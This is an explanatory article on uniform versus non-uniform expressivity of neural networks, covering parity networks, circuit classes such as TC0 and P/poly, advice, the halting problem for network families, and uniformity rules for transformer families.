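# Uniform and non-uniform expressivity in neural networks: what changes when the network may grow with its input

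## What is the difference between one network for all inputs and one network for each input size?

The expressivity of a neural network architecture is the range of functions that networks of that design can compute, whether or not training would find them. *Uniform expressivity* is what a single network with fixed parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can compute correctly on inputs of every size. A released language model, for example, uses the same parameters to process a six-word question and a sixty-page contract. *Non-uniform expressivity* is what networks can compute when each input size may have its own network, with its own parameters and possibly far more of them.

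Allowing a different network for each input size is less artificial than it sounds, since companies do build new, bigger networks when they want longer inputs. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites Meta's move from Llama 2 to Llama 3, which raised the context window (the longest text the model accepts) from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens and doubled the width of the largest model. Each of those models is one fixed network, but the series looks more like a *network family*, a sequence of networks with one member for each input size.

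### The two definitions

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about each possible input, such as whether a string of bits contains more 1s than 0s. The function f represents the problem, with f(x) = 1 if the answer for input x is yes and f(x) = 0 if it is no. The size of x, written n, is the number of bits or words in x, or the number of vertices if x is a graph.

For "network", the definition that Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto (2024), in *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?*, use will do. A network alternates affine maps T_i, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, with a fixed non-linear function σ, the activation, which acts on each coordinate separately:

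N = T_k ∘ σ ∘ T_{k−1} ∘ σ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T_0

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. Each coordinate of an inner layer is a unit, and the network's size is the total number of coordinates in all its layers, including input and output. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation relu(z) = max(0, z). A threshold gate is an activation that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The notation [sum ≥ 3] means a gate with threshold 3.

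The two notions now differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

- Uniform: there is a network N such that, for every n and every input x of size n, N(x) = f(x).
- Non-uniform: for every n there is a network N_n such that, for every input x of size n, N_n(x) = f(x).

A family of networks can compute anything a single fixed network can, because every N_n may be the same network N. The converse can fail. The non-uniform definition doesn't require the networks for different input sizes, such as N_5 and N_6, to be related, so a family can even solve problems that no computer program can solve.

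Exact equality is too strict a requirement when outputs are real numbers. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto, who work on graphs, instead require that, for some ε below 1/2, the output is at least 1 − ε when the answer is yes and at most ε when it is no. In the uniform case, the same network and the same ε must work for all graphs, so the gap between yes and no outputs cannot shrink to zero as the graphs grow.

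Without a limit on size, every decision problem on bit strings has a network family, so non-uniform expressivity excludes no such problem. There are only 2^n strings of n bits, so N_n can have one threshold gate for each string a whose answer is yes. The gate has weight +1 wherever a has a 1, weight −1 wherever a has a 0, and a threshold equal to the number of 1s in a. It outputs 1 on a and 0 on every other string of length n, so the sum of all the gates is f. This construction can take up to 2^n gates, so results in the non-uniform setting usually bound growth, most often by requiring the size of N_n to stay below some polynomial in n. *On The Uniform Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Rosenbluth, 2025) distinguishes three grades of expressivity: non-uniform with no limit on size, non-uniform with polynomial size, and uniform.

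Researchers disagree about how useful the non-uniform notion is. Rosenbluth thinks it has little practical use because a non-uniform model computes "a sort of lookup table" for the graphs of one size, rather than an algorithm as a uniform model does. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, grants that an infinite set of algorithms, one for each input length, looks unrealistic, but defends it as a model of real programs that exploit a known upper limit on their inputs. He considers 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula of a certain standard form, and asks whether a program with a billion lines of code might solve it quickly on every formula with fewer than a billion clauses. This question can be posed only in a theory that lets the program grow with its input.

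Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, agree with Rosenbluth for a more philosophical reason. They ask what "feasible computation" should mean, and argue that it has to mean one procedure for all lengths. They accept, however, that nothing follows from a 32-bit adder failing on 40-bit numbers, because each member of a family only has to handle inputs of its own size.

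### Parity, solved both ways

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. In a 1985 report on training networks by gradient descent, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams call it very difficult because the most similar strings, those that differ in a single bit, need opposite answers.

Take a feedforward network first, that is, one in which signals pass from input to output once, without loops. For n bits it needs n threshold gates,

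h_k = [x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≥ k], for k = 1, …, n,

and its output is h_1 − h_2 + h_3 − h_4 + …, up to h_n. If the string contains m ones, then the gates h_1 to h_m output 1 and the rest output 0. The output is therefore an alternating sum of m ones, which is 1 for odd m and 0 for even m. On the string 1011 the sum is 3, so h_1, h_2 and h_3 are 1 and h_4 is 0, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. The number of 1s is odd.

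A network can learn this design through training. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on parity for strings of two to eight bits, and the hidden units (those between input and output) each came to switch on at a different count, with output weights of alternating sign. One network with four inputs and four hidden units learned this solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen possible strings. It counted the 0s instead of the 1s, but the principle is the same.

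The four-bit network cannot handle five-bit inputs because it has no input for x_5. The five-bit network needs a new connection from x_5 to each of the old gates and a fifth gate with output weight +1. The network for n bits has n² weights into the gates, n thresholds and n output weights, for a total of 24 parameters when n is 4 and 1,002,000 when n is 1,000. The networks form a family regular enough that a short program could write out any member.

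A recurrent network reads the bits one at a time and keeps a state s, which starts at 0. On reading a bit x it replaces s by

s' = relu(s + x) − 2·relu(s + x − 1).

The sum s + x is 0, 1 or 2, and the formula turns these into 0, 1 and 0. So the state flips when the bit is 1 and otherwise stays the same. On 1011 it goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, drops to 0 and ends at 1, again giving the answer "odd". The update is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is parity for two bits. XOR is a common teaching example, and *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (Cinar and Gaussier, 2020) presents it with the same layout of two hidden ReLU units. The same eight parameters (four weights into the two units, two biases and two output weights) work for a string of any length. Since the state is always exactly 0 or 1, longer strings don't require more digits of precision.

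Unrolling the recurrent network over its n steps gives a family of feedforward networks, one for each input length n. The textbook chapter *Recurrent Neural Networks* describes an unrolled recurrent network as a feedforward network whose layers share their parameters across time steps. For parity, the unrolled network has n layers of two units each.

A much smaller family also computes parity. Rumelhart and colleagues state that parity on n bits takes at least n hidden units, but their claim applies to their own layout, and a deeper network can use fewer. If n is at most 2^m and s is the number of 1s, the expression relu(s) − 2·relu(s − 2^(m−1)) leaves s unchanged up to the midpoint 2^(m−1) and maps any larger s to 2^m − s. This fold preserves parity and halves the range. Each later fold uses half the previous midpoint, so after m folds the result is 0 or 1, which is the parity of s. For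 1011, the count 3 becomes 1 at the first fold and stays 1 at the second. The last fold uses the same formula that the recurrent network applies at every step.

| Design for parity | Units for 4 bits | Units for 1,000 bits | Hidden layers or steps | One network for every n? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 8 | about 5 × 10^300 | 1 | no |
| Counting gates | 4 | 1,000 | 1 | no |
| Folding | 4 | 20 | log₂ n, rounded up | no |
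| Recurrent update | 2 | 2, used over and over | n | yes |

Parity does not separate uniform from non-uniform expressivity, because both a fixed network and families of very modest size can solve it. The counting network uses the same small number of layers for any string length but needs more units as the string grows, while the recurrent network always has two units and takes longer on longer strings.

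### How some networks accept inputs of any size

Plain feedforward networks always need a family, with one network for each input size. As Rosenbluth notes, a network's input dimension is the number of columns of its first weight matrix, so it can't take an input with even one extra number.

A parity network built for 1,000 bits also works on shorter strings if they are padded with zeros. But this still sets a maximum length, which changes the problem. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, survey results in which a problem is a *language*, the set of strings whose answer is yes. They point out that with a maximum length every language is finite, and many of the classes of languages that the theory is meant to distinguish collapse into one. They also observe that the maximum keeps rising in practice.

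Three common architectures get round the obstacle by using the same weights again and again.

A **recurrent network** applies one update rule, with the same parameters, to each element of a sequence in turn, as in the parity example. *Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of the *Deep Learning* textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that a network with separate parameters for each time step could not generalise to sequence lengths absent from its training. It would also have to learn separately how to recognise a year as the second word of a sentence and as the sixth.

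A **transformer**, the architecture behind today's language models, handles all positions of the sequence in parallel. It turns each word or symbol into a vector and adds a *position encoding*, numbers that tell the network where the element stands. Each layer then does two things. In the attention step, every position collects information from the others. If z is the vector at one position and x_1, …, x_n are the vectors of the whole sequence, the layer computes

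score_j = (Qz)·(Kx_j)/√d,  α_j = e^(score_j) / (e^(score_1) + … + e^(score_n)),  output = α_1Vx_1 + … + α_nVx_n,

where Q, K and V are matrices of learned weights and d is the length of the vectors Qz and Kx_j. The α_j are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average. After that, one small feedforward network processes the vector at each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. The length n enters only as the number of terms in the sums. The matrices have the same shape for ten words as for ten thousand.

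A **graph neural network** (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of vertices with edges between some of them. Each vertex has a vector. In each round, the GNN computes the sum, average or maximum of the vectors of each vertex's neighbours, and one shared network combines the result with the vertex's own vector. Rosenbluth observes that every GNN can technically run on graphs of all sizes because all vertices follow the same rule.

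A recurrent network, a transformer or a GNN will return some answer for an input of any size, but that answer may be wrong. Uniform expressivity is about which functions have a single network that gives the correct answer for every input. Theorists can still study families of these networks, with a different network for each input size. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023), by Grohe, includes a model that does this with GNNs, although weight sharing lets each GNN accept graphs of any size.

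The distinction is less clear for transformers, because parts of the design can depend on the input length n without the whole network changing. Strobl and colleagues list several such cases. Some position encodings use n, such as the fraction i/n for the i-th element. Many proofs let the *precision*, the number of bits the network uses to store each value, grow like log n. A few constructions change the parameters with n, which Strobl and colleagues consider a stronger dependence because each maximum length would require training a different transformer. A few also increase the width, which they consider stronger still. London and Kanade describe the same range in earlier work, from choosing all parameters freely for every n to using a single position encoding for all lengths.

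Papers differ on which architectures they call uniform. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) calls transformers a non-uniform model of computation and recurrent networks a uniform one, while Ladha and colleagues list neural networks in general among the non-uniform models. By the definitions above, the label depends on how a particular theorem is set up, not on the architecture. For example, a transformer with fixed weights and a position encoding that works at every length is one network for all inputs, and so is uniform.

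### Circuits, and the classes AC0, TC0 and P

Most results about families of networks borrow their vocabulary from complexity theory, the study of the resources computation requires, which used families long before transformers existed. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of logical gates without loops. It takes n input bits, each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the bits that reach it, and one gate gives the output. Its size is the number of gates (some authors also count the inputs), and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Like a plain feedforward network, a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of all lengths requires a *circuit family* C_1, C_2, C_3 and so on, with one circuit for each input size. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), stress that in the basic definition the circuits for different input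 sizes need not be related.

Two classes of problems come up constantly:

- AC0 contains the problems that circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 is the same with threshold gates added.

These classes are relevant because their circuits have constant depth, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers however long its input is. A feedforward network of threshold gates is already a threshold circuit, with small changes. The gates in London and Kanade's definition have no weights, but three wires can replace an integer weight of 3, and a NOT gate with a shifted threshold can replace a negative weight. For example, the parity network for four bits outputs h_1 − h_2 + h_3 − h_4. As a circuit, this becomes the gate [h_1 + (NOT h_2) + h_3 + (NOT h_4) ≥ 3], which gives the same answers.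 The counting network from 1985 is therefore also a proof that parity lies in TC0.

Parity is not in AC0. Williams recounts that Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity, and that later work raised the required size to exponential. The result holds even if the circuit for each input size n is chosen arbitrarily. It follows that TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, and parity has since been the standard test case for weak models, including transformers.

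The class P, by contrast, is uniform by definition. It contains the problems that a single program solves in polynomial time, meaning that one Turing machine (the standard idealised computer, with unlimited memory) answers every input of size n within about n^k steps, with the same exponent k for all n. Its non-uniform counterpart is P/poly, which Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) describe in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* as the class of problems that circuit families of polynomial size solve, with no limit on depth.

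A *building rule*, which complexity theorists call a uniformity condition, is a compromise between a single program and an arbitrary family of circuits. It requires that some program with limited time or memory can write out the n-th circuit, given n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), for instance, uses a rule that lets the program's working memory grow only like log n. The counting circuits for parity satisfy this rule because the program that writes them needs little more than a few counters. Under this rule, TC0 lies inside P and is widely believed to be smaller than P.

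A "uniform circuit family" in this sense is still a family, with one circuit for each input size, rather than one fixed network. The circuits can grow with the input, so a proof that some architecture matches "uniform TC0" may well let the architecture grow too. Papers also differ in whether AC and TC, used without a qualifier, mean the uniform or the non-uniform classes. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) takes them to be non-uniform unless it states otherwise, whereas Strobl and colleagues assume a strict rule for building the circuits when they describe how the classes relate. A reader who misses the convention can mistake a statement about arbitrary families for one about families that a program can build.

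### The universal approximation theorem is about something else

The best-known theorem on the expressivity of neural networks settles neither of the two questions. The universal approximation theorem, for which Strobl and colleagues cite papers of 1989 by Hornik and colleagues and by Cybenko, concerns continuous functions f of a fixed number of real variables on a closed and bounded domain K. For every such f and every ε > 0 there is a network N_ε with

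|N_ε(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for all x in K.

Universal approximation theorems fix the number of inputs, so they don't imply anything about longer strings or bigger graphs. The network grows as the allowed error ε shrinks. These theorems provide a network for each level of accuracy, much as the non-uniform definition provides one for each input size. Not every way of growing the network is enough. *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators* (2026) finds conditions under which fully connected ReLU networks with bounded depth and bounded weights are not universal, and adding width beyond a certain scale does not help.

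Mathematicians call this kind of result *uniform approximation*, or approximation in the sup norm, because one error bound ε covers all the inputs in the domain. This sense of "uniform" is unrelated to uniform expressivity. If a theorem guarantees uniform approximation but uses a different network for each input size, it is still a non-uniform expressivity result.

The bounded domain matters as much as the fixed number of inputs. Rosenbluth's example is f(x) = x². A ReLU network with one input computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, because it has finitely many units and each is linear except where it switches on or off. To the right of the last bend, the network computes a straight line ax + b, and the difference x² − ax − b grows without limit. So no ReLU network approximates x² to within ε on the whole line, however large ε is.

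A network with one hidden layer can approximate x² to within an error ε on any interval from −M to M. Straight pieces of length h that join points on the curve differ from x² by at most h²/4, so about M/√ε pieces are enough, and the layer needs roughly one unit per piece. For an error of 0.01, that means 100 pieces when M is 10 and 10,000 when M is 1,000. Although the input is always a single number and only its magnitude grows, the example shows the difference between the two notions of expressivity, because each interval has a network that works but no single network works for all intervals.

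## How can a family of networks solve a problem that no program can solve?

The standard example is a version of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program does this correctly in every case. If such a program H existed, a programmer could write a program D that reads the code of any program p, uses H to predict whether p halts when given its own code as input, and does the opposite. D loops forever if the prediction is "halts" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". When D is given its own code, the prediction is wrong either way.

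A small change turns the halting problem into a problem for networks. MIT's *A Note on the Non-Uniform Model of Computation* assigns a halting question to each number n by reading n's binary digits as a program followed by an input for it. If the digits don't form a valid program, the answer is no. In the *unary halting problem*, the answer for a string of n ones is yes if the n-th program halts on its input. The answer for any string containing a 0 is no.

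One threshold gate per input length solves it:

A family of networks can solve a problem that no program can solve because it has a separate network for each input length, and no program has to be able to construct them all. For example, let N_n be a single threshold unit that takes n bits and outputs 1 if x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n ≥ θ_n, and 0 otherwise. Let θ_n = n if the n-th program halts and θ_n = n + 1 if it doesn't. Given n ones, N_n outputs 1 exactly when the n-th program halts. A program that computed the same outputs for every n would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

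A string that contains a 0 sums to at most n − 1, so the gate outputs 0. The string of n ones sums to n, which reaches the threshold only if θ_n is n. If the inputs can only be strings of ones, the gate isn't needed, and course notes from Boston University use a circuit that is just a constant, 0 or 1.

So a tiny correct network exists for every n. But no program can output θ_n for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem. We could tell whether any program stops on a given input by finding the pair's number n and checking whether θ_n is n or n + 1. Running all the programs in parallel would eventually confirm every case of θ_n = n, but it would not settle the other cases, because a program that has not stopped yet may still stop later.

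### An infinite description

The definition of a family requires only that the right network exist for each n, not that anyone can find it. A program is a finite text that must handle every input, while an arbitrary family is an infinite list of networks, each of which can add information that the earlier ones lack. In the halting example, each network adds one bit.

The family is correct at every input length and no program is, but this difference depends on the list being infinite. For the first thousand values of n, the thresholds are just a thousand bits, and some program stores exactly those bits in a table. That program is correct on every string of up to a thousand symbols, although possibly nobody knows which program it is.

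MIT's note adds a counting argument to show how common such problems are. Programs are finite texts, so one infinite list can hold them all. Each one-gate family corresponds to an infinite sequence of thresholds, each chosen freely as n or n + 1, and Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no list can hold all such sequences. Almost every such sequence therefore gives a problem that a one-gate family solves and no program does. Unless its weights are real numbers with unlimited digits, a single fixed network also has a finite description, so it can't solve a problem that no program can.

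### Lookup tables, and how to make them look small

If size is unlimited, the network for inputs of length n can store the answers for all 2^n strings. Such a table takes on the order of n·2^n AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each (Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity*, 2007 textbook draft).

Most functions can't be computed with anything much smaller. There are 2^(2^n) functions on n bits, because each of the 2^n inputs can have either answer. Arora and Barak count at most s^(3s) circuits of size s. If s is 2^n/(10n), that is fewer than 2^(0.3·2^n) circuits, enough to compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. For n of at least 100, almost every function therefore needs a circuit of size 2^n/(10n) or more, which is about 10^27 at n = 100. The argument doesn't identify any particular function that is this hard.

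Networks of ReLU units seem to do far better. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) proves that a constant multiple of √(2^n) units is enough to compute any function on n bits, even if each unit takes only a few inputs. For n = 20, the truth table has 1,048,576 rows, and √(2^n) is 1,024.

The construction splits the input string in half. For each possible first half, the network stores one number whose binary digits are the answers for all possible second halves. The first half of the input selects a stored number, and the second half selects the digit of that number that gives the answer.

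For parity on four bits, if the first half of the input is 00 or 11, the answers for the second halves 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which form the number 6 in binary. If the first half is 01 or 10, the answers are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which form 9. On the input 1011, the first half, 10, selects the number 9. The network then extracts the binary digits of 9 from left to right. Since 9 is at least 8, the first digit is 1, and subtracting 8 leaves 1. This is less than 4 and less than 2, so the next two digits are 0, and the last digit is 1. The second half, 11, selects the last digit, so the output is 1, which is correct because 1011 has three 1s, an odd number.

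With n inputs, the construction stores about 2^(n/2) numbers of 2^(n/2) digits each, or 2^n digits in total, which is the whole table. It has moved the table from the units into the weights, which a count of units leaves out. He and Papakonstantinou therefore propose to measure a network by the number of bits needed to write its weights as fractions. By this measure the saving disappears, because for large n some functions need more than 2^(n−1)/n bits, roughly the size that Boolean circuits need. In the non-uniform setting, a bound on the number of units means little unless the weights are also limited.

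### Polynomial size and advice

Almost every function is too complex for networks whose size, including their weights, grows only polynomially with the input. The unary halting problem is an exception. No program can solve it, but a family of networks can, using a single gate for each input length.

P/poly, the class of problems that circuit families of polynomial size solve, gets its name from a second definition, which uses a single program and *advice*. Advice is extra information that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. A problem f is in P/poly if there are a polynomial-time program M and advice strings α_1, α_2, α_3 and so on, with lengths below some polynomial in n, such that

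M(x, α_n) = f(x) for every n and every x of length n.

All inputs of length n share the string α_n. For the unary halting problem, one bit of advice per length is enough.

Arora and Barak prove that the two definitions give the same class. Suppose first that a problem has small circuits. Then α_n can be a description of the circuit C_n, and M can be a general-purpose program that reads the description and evaluates the circuit on x, gate by gate. The description is short. In a circuit with 1,000 nodes, two bits give a node's type and ten bits identify each of its two inputs, so 22,000 bits describe the whole circuit.

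Suppose that a problem has a polynomial-time program M with advice. A circuit can simulate M step by step. We first rewrite M so that the movements of its read/write heads depend only on the length of the input, which at most squares the running time. Each step then depends on a few earlier steps whose positions are known in advance, so a small block of gates, the same for every step, can compute it. Chaining these blocks gives a circuit of polynomial size with two groups of inputs, one for x and one for the advice. Fixing the advice inputs to the bits of α_n leaves a circuit C_n that takes only x.

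Families of ReLU networks of polynomial size also solve exactly the problems in P/poly, if a network's size includes the bits of its weights. A few ReLU units can replace any AND, OR or NOT gate, and He and Papakonstantinou show that a program can evaluate a network in time polynomial in the length of its description.

Cryptographers usually require a code to withstand attackers with advice. According to MIT's note, this is because advice stands for precomputation, a large amount of work that an attacker does once and then reuses. The note's example is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line. When many users relied on the same fixed prime, attackers could do the slow part of the calculation once for that prime and then break individual exchanges quickly.

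### How coin flips become advice

Advice can also replace randomness. Adleman, Bennett and Gill showed that P/poly contains every problem for which some polynomial-time program that flips coins is right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. Their argument proves that the advice exists but doesn't show how to find it.

The first step is to make errors rare by running the program m times with fresh coin flips and taking the majority answer. By a standard bound, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−m/18), so 125 runs bring the probability of a wrong answer below 1/1,024.

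There are 1,024 inputs of length n = 10. We can make a table with one row for each input and one column for each possible sequence of coin flips in the 125 runs, and mark every cell in which the vote is wrong. Fewer than 1/1,024 of the cells in each row are marked, so the whole table has fewer marks than columns. At least one column therefore has no marks. Its coin flips give the right answer on all 1,024 inputs, so they can serve as the advice α_10.

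For general n, the error must fall below 1/2^n, which takes about 12.5n runs. The advice is about 12.5n times as long as the coin flips for one run, so its length stays polynomial in n.

A fixed list of bases for the Miller-Rabin primality test is an example of such advice. The test checks a number against randomly chosen bases, and a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases. For numbers of up to 32 bits, the bases 2, 7 and 61 are enough to detect every composite, so they can replace the random choices. Finding a short list that is guaranteed to work for longer numbers may take a lot of computation.

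The result on coin flips is only weak evidence that advice adds power, according to MIT's note, because theorists expect that ordinary polynomial-time programs can already solve any problem that randomised ones can. The halting example, however, proves that P/poly is larger than P.

### What advice probably cannot do

A theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980 makes it unlikely that polynomially many bits of advice can settle every question, even though one bit can settle an undecidable one. The theorem concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and 3SAT is a special case of it. SAT is the best-known of the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly.

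The theorem also needs the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of classes above NP. Its levels correspond to statements with more and more alternations of "there is" and "for all". The Karp–Lipton theorem, in a version that Michael Sipser improved, is this:

If NP is contained in P/poly, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

Collapse means that further alternations add no expressive power, so a statement with a hundred of them reduces to one with two. Most complexity theorists think no such collapse occurs, so they doubt that SAT has polynomial-size circuits.

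The proof reverses the order of two quantifiers. Take a statement of the form "for all u there is a v such that φ(u, v) is true", where φ is a formula. If SAT has small circuits, then small circuits can also find a satisfying v by fixing its bits one at a time and checking after each whether the rest can still be completed. The statement is then equivalent to "there is a circuit w such that, for all u, φ(u, w(u)) is true". If the original statement is true, the search circuit is a suitable w. If it is false, some u has no satisfying v, so every circuit fails on that u. Because w has only polynomially many bits, the new statement belongs to the second level of the hierarchy, and the same exchange reduces the higher levels to the second.

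The number of questions at each input length roughly explains the contrast with the halting problem. The unary halting problem has one open question for each length n, and one bit of advice answers it. SAT has exponentially many formulas of length n, and the same polynomially many bits of advice must work for all of them.

The Karp–Lipton theorem is only conditional, and a direct proof that SAT needs large circuits would be far harder. Arora and Barak reported in 2007 that the best known lower bound for a problem in NP was 5n gates. The theorem also describes only growth as n goes to infinity, so it doesn't exclude a small circuit for formulas with up to 100,000 variables. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that searches for such a circuit.

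### Building rules

A building rule requires a program that produces the n-th circuit from n, which removes the undecidable problems. By convention, the program receives n as a string of n ones, written 1^n, so "polynomial time" means polynomial in n rather than in the much smaller number of digits of n. Three common rules differ in the resources they allow the program.

Under *polynomial-time uniformity*, or P-uniformity, a program writes out the full description of C_n in polynomial time.

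Under *logarithmic-space uniformity*, also called logspace or L-uniformity, the program may use only about log n bits of working memory, not counting the output. For n = 1,000,000, a counter up to n takes 20 bits, so the program can keep a handful of counters but can't store the circuit it is describing. Arora and Barak require the program to compute three things within this memory: how many nodes C_n has, what type node i is, and whether a wire runs from node i to node j. A program with so little memory can pass through only polynomially many states before repeating one, so every logspace-uniform family is also P-uniform.

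*DLOGTIME (deterministic logarithmic time) uniformity* limits the program to about log n steps, which is too few to write out a circuit or even read all of the string 1^n. The program only answers questions about single connections. Given two gate numbers in binary and a gate type, it checks whether the first gate has that type and whether a wire runs between the two gates. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* uses an equivalent version, in which a formula of first-order logic with addition, multiplication and comparison of positions describes the connections. Every family that satisfies this rule also satisfies the logspace rule.

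The counting network for parity is regular enough to meet the strictest of these conditions. Every input connects to every counting gate, gate k has threshold k, and the sign of its output weight depends only on whether k is odd, which can be read from the last binary digit of k.

Any computable rule for building the networks, however slow, would exclude the halting problem. Limits on time and memory stop the builder from solving the problem itself and storing the answers in the networks. For example, suppose a unary problem is decidable but takes an extremely long computation. A builder without limits could run that computation for each n and set the threshold of a single gate to output the answer. Similarly, a polynomial-time builder could solve any unary problem in P and store the answers in constant-depth circuits. For AC0 and TC0, theorists therefore prefer logspace or DLOGTIME rules,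 which limit the builder's computation further.

Limits on advice can have the same effect. *Complexity-Restricted Advice Functions* (Köbler and Thierauf, 1991) studies the classes that result from restricting how hard the advice may be to compute. For instance, if a polynomial-time program can compute α_n from 1^n, the main program can compute it too, so the problem is in P. Building rules also matter for impossibility proofs. *On Uniformity and Circuit Lower Bounds* (Santhanam and Williams, 2014), for example, proves lower bounds against "medium-uniform" circuits.

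### Families with a rule decide exactly P

Under any of the three rules, circuit families of polynomial size and unlimited depth decide exactly the problems in P. This result appears as a collapse of P/poly to P in Aalto University's lecture slides, *CS-E4530 Computational Complexity Theory / Lecture 15*.

In one direction, a program given an input x of length n can build C_n and evaluate it on x, all in polynomial time. The other direction reuses the step-by-step simulation of a program by a circuit. The blocks of that circuit are identical and wired in a fixed pattern, so a very limited program can describe the circuit.

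He and Papakonstantinou proved the corresponding theorem for neural networks: P-uniform families of ReLU networks with rational weights decide exactly the problems in P. The hard part is showing that a program can evaluate such a network quickly, because the numbers inside might become too long to compute with efficiently. This does happen in other models of computation. For example, a machine that can multiply whole numbers of any length in one step can square a number k times to get one with about 2^k digits. In polynomial time, such a machine can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory.

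A ReLU network can't square its values, because it only multiplies them by fixed weights and adds the results. He and Papakonstantinou show that if the network's description has T bits, no value exceeds T^T·(2^T)^T, a number with about T² + T·log T bits, or around a million bits for T = 1,000. The denominators of the fractions also stay below 2^T, so a computer can do exact arithmetic on the values in polynomial time.

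The rule also excludes the lookup table hidden in the weights. A builder that runs in polynomial time can write only polynomially many digits, so it cannot write a table with 2^n entries, whether as units or as weights.

### Uniform families of transformers

London and Kanade carried the logspace rule over to transformers in 2025, as a middle ground between one model for all lengths and a free choice of model for each. In their definition, a family T_1, T_2, T_3 and so on is logspace uniform if there are two programs that use logarithmic memory:

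- M_1 receives 1^n and outputs the weights and biases of T_n.
- M_2 receives 1^n and a position i in binary, and outputs φ(i, n), the position encoding of the i-th element in an input of length n.

Studies of transformers whose numbers have a constant number of bits need a definition that lets the network grow with its input. If each number has 4 bits, a vector of 5 numbers can take 2^20 values, which is just enough to tell a million positions apart. Longer inputs need longer vectors, so the width must grow like log n for an input of length n. A single fixed transformer therefore can't handle inputs of every length.

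The 2026 paper on padded transformers generalizes the definition by allowing any complexity class in place of logarithmic memory. It calls the special case of one fixed transformer *fully uniform*. In this case, M_1 gives the same output for every n, and all lengths share one position encoding scheme.

The separate program for position encodings matters because, according to the same paper, the encodings can give a transformer facts that it can't compute for itself, such as the result of dividing one position number by another. They depend on the input's length and the position but not on the input's content, so they act much like advice. Without the rule that a program must compute them, even a transformer with fixed weights could solve the unary halting problem on strings of ones. The encoding φ(i) could contain an extra bit that is 1 if the i-th program halts. This encoding is the same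 for all lengths, and the transformer only has to read the extra bit at the last position. Calling such a model "one network for all inputs" would be misleading, since its position encodings form an infinite list that no program can generate.

The rules allow the following range between a single network and an arbitrary family. The third column assumes polynomial-size circuits with no depth limit.

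| Kind of family | What determines the n-th member | Problems that circuits of this kind decide | Includes unary halting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | nothing, all members are the same | not applicable, since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs | no, if a program can compute all its parameters and encodings |
| DLOGTIME uniform | a program that answers questions about single wires in about log n steps | P | no |
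| Logspace uniform | a program with about log n bits of memory | P | no |
| P-uniform | a program that runs in polynomial time | P | no |
| Arbitrary | no rule | P/poly | yes |

In constant depth, different uniformity rules may give different classes. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* distinguishes first-order uniform TC0 from logspace-uniform TC0, which contains it. When the depth can grow like log n, the two rules give the same class, because circuits of that depth can carry out any logspace construction themselves.

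### Is training a building rule?

In practice, the weights of a large network come from training, not from a logspace program. The definitions of uniformity don't mention training, so any conclusion about how they apply to it is an inference. A training run is a computation that takes an architecture, a data set, a random seed and a number of steps, and outputs weights. If a fixed program derived all four inputs from n, then "train a network for length n" would be a building rule in the broad sense, and the resulting family could not solve an undecidable problem.

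Whether training would qualify as one of the three efficient rules depends on how much time and memory it needs. Rumelhart and colleagues could train their four-bit parity network on every possible string. This is impractical for long inputs, because at n = 40 a single pass would take about a trillion examples. To be a polynomial-time rule, training would have to succeed with polynomially many examples and steps. Even then, it probably wouldn't directly qualify as a logspace rule, since gradient descent keeps all the weights in memory and revises them repeatedly.

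The data are a bigger obstacle, because a training set is only as computable as the source of its labels. For the unary halting problem, one correctly labelled example per length would be enough to train the right network, because the label on the string of n ones is the missing bit. The whole family would still be beyond any program, since no program can supply all the labels. Text and labels from people likewise bring outside information into a training run, and they are fixed before the user's input arrives. In this respect training data resemble advice more than a building rule. They also fit what cryptographers call precomputation, in which someone does a large amount of work once and uses the result on many inputs.

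Companies also change the architecture and the data from one context length to the next, and no program determines those changes from n.

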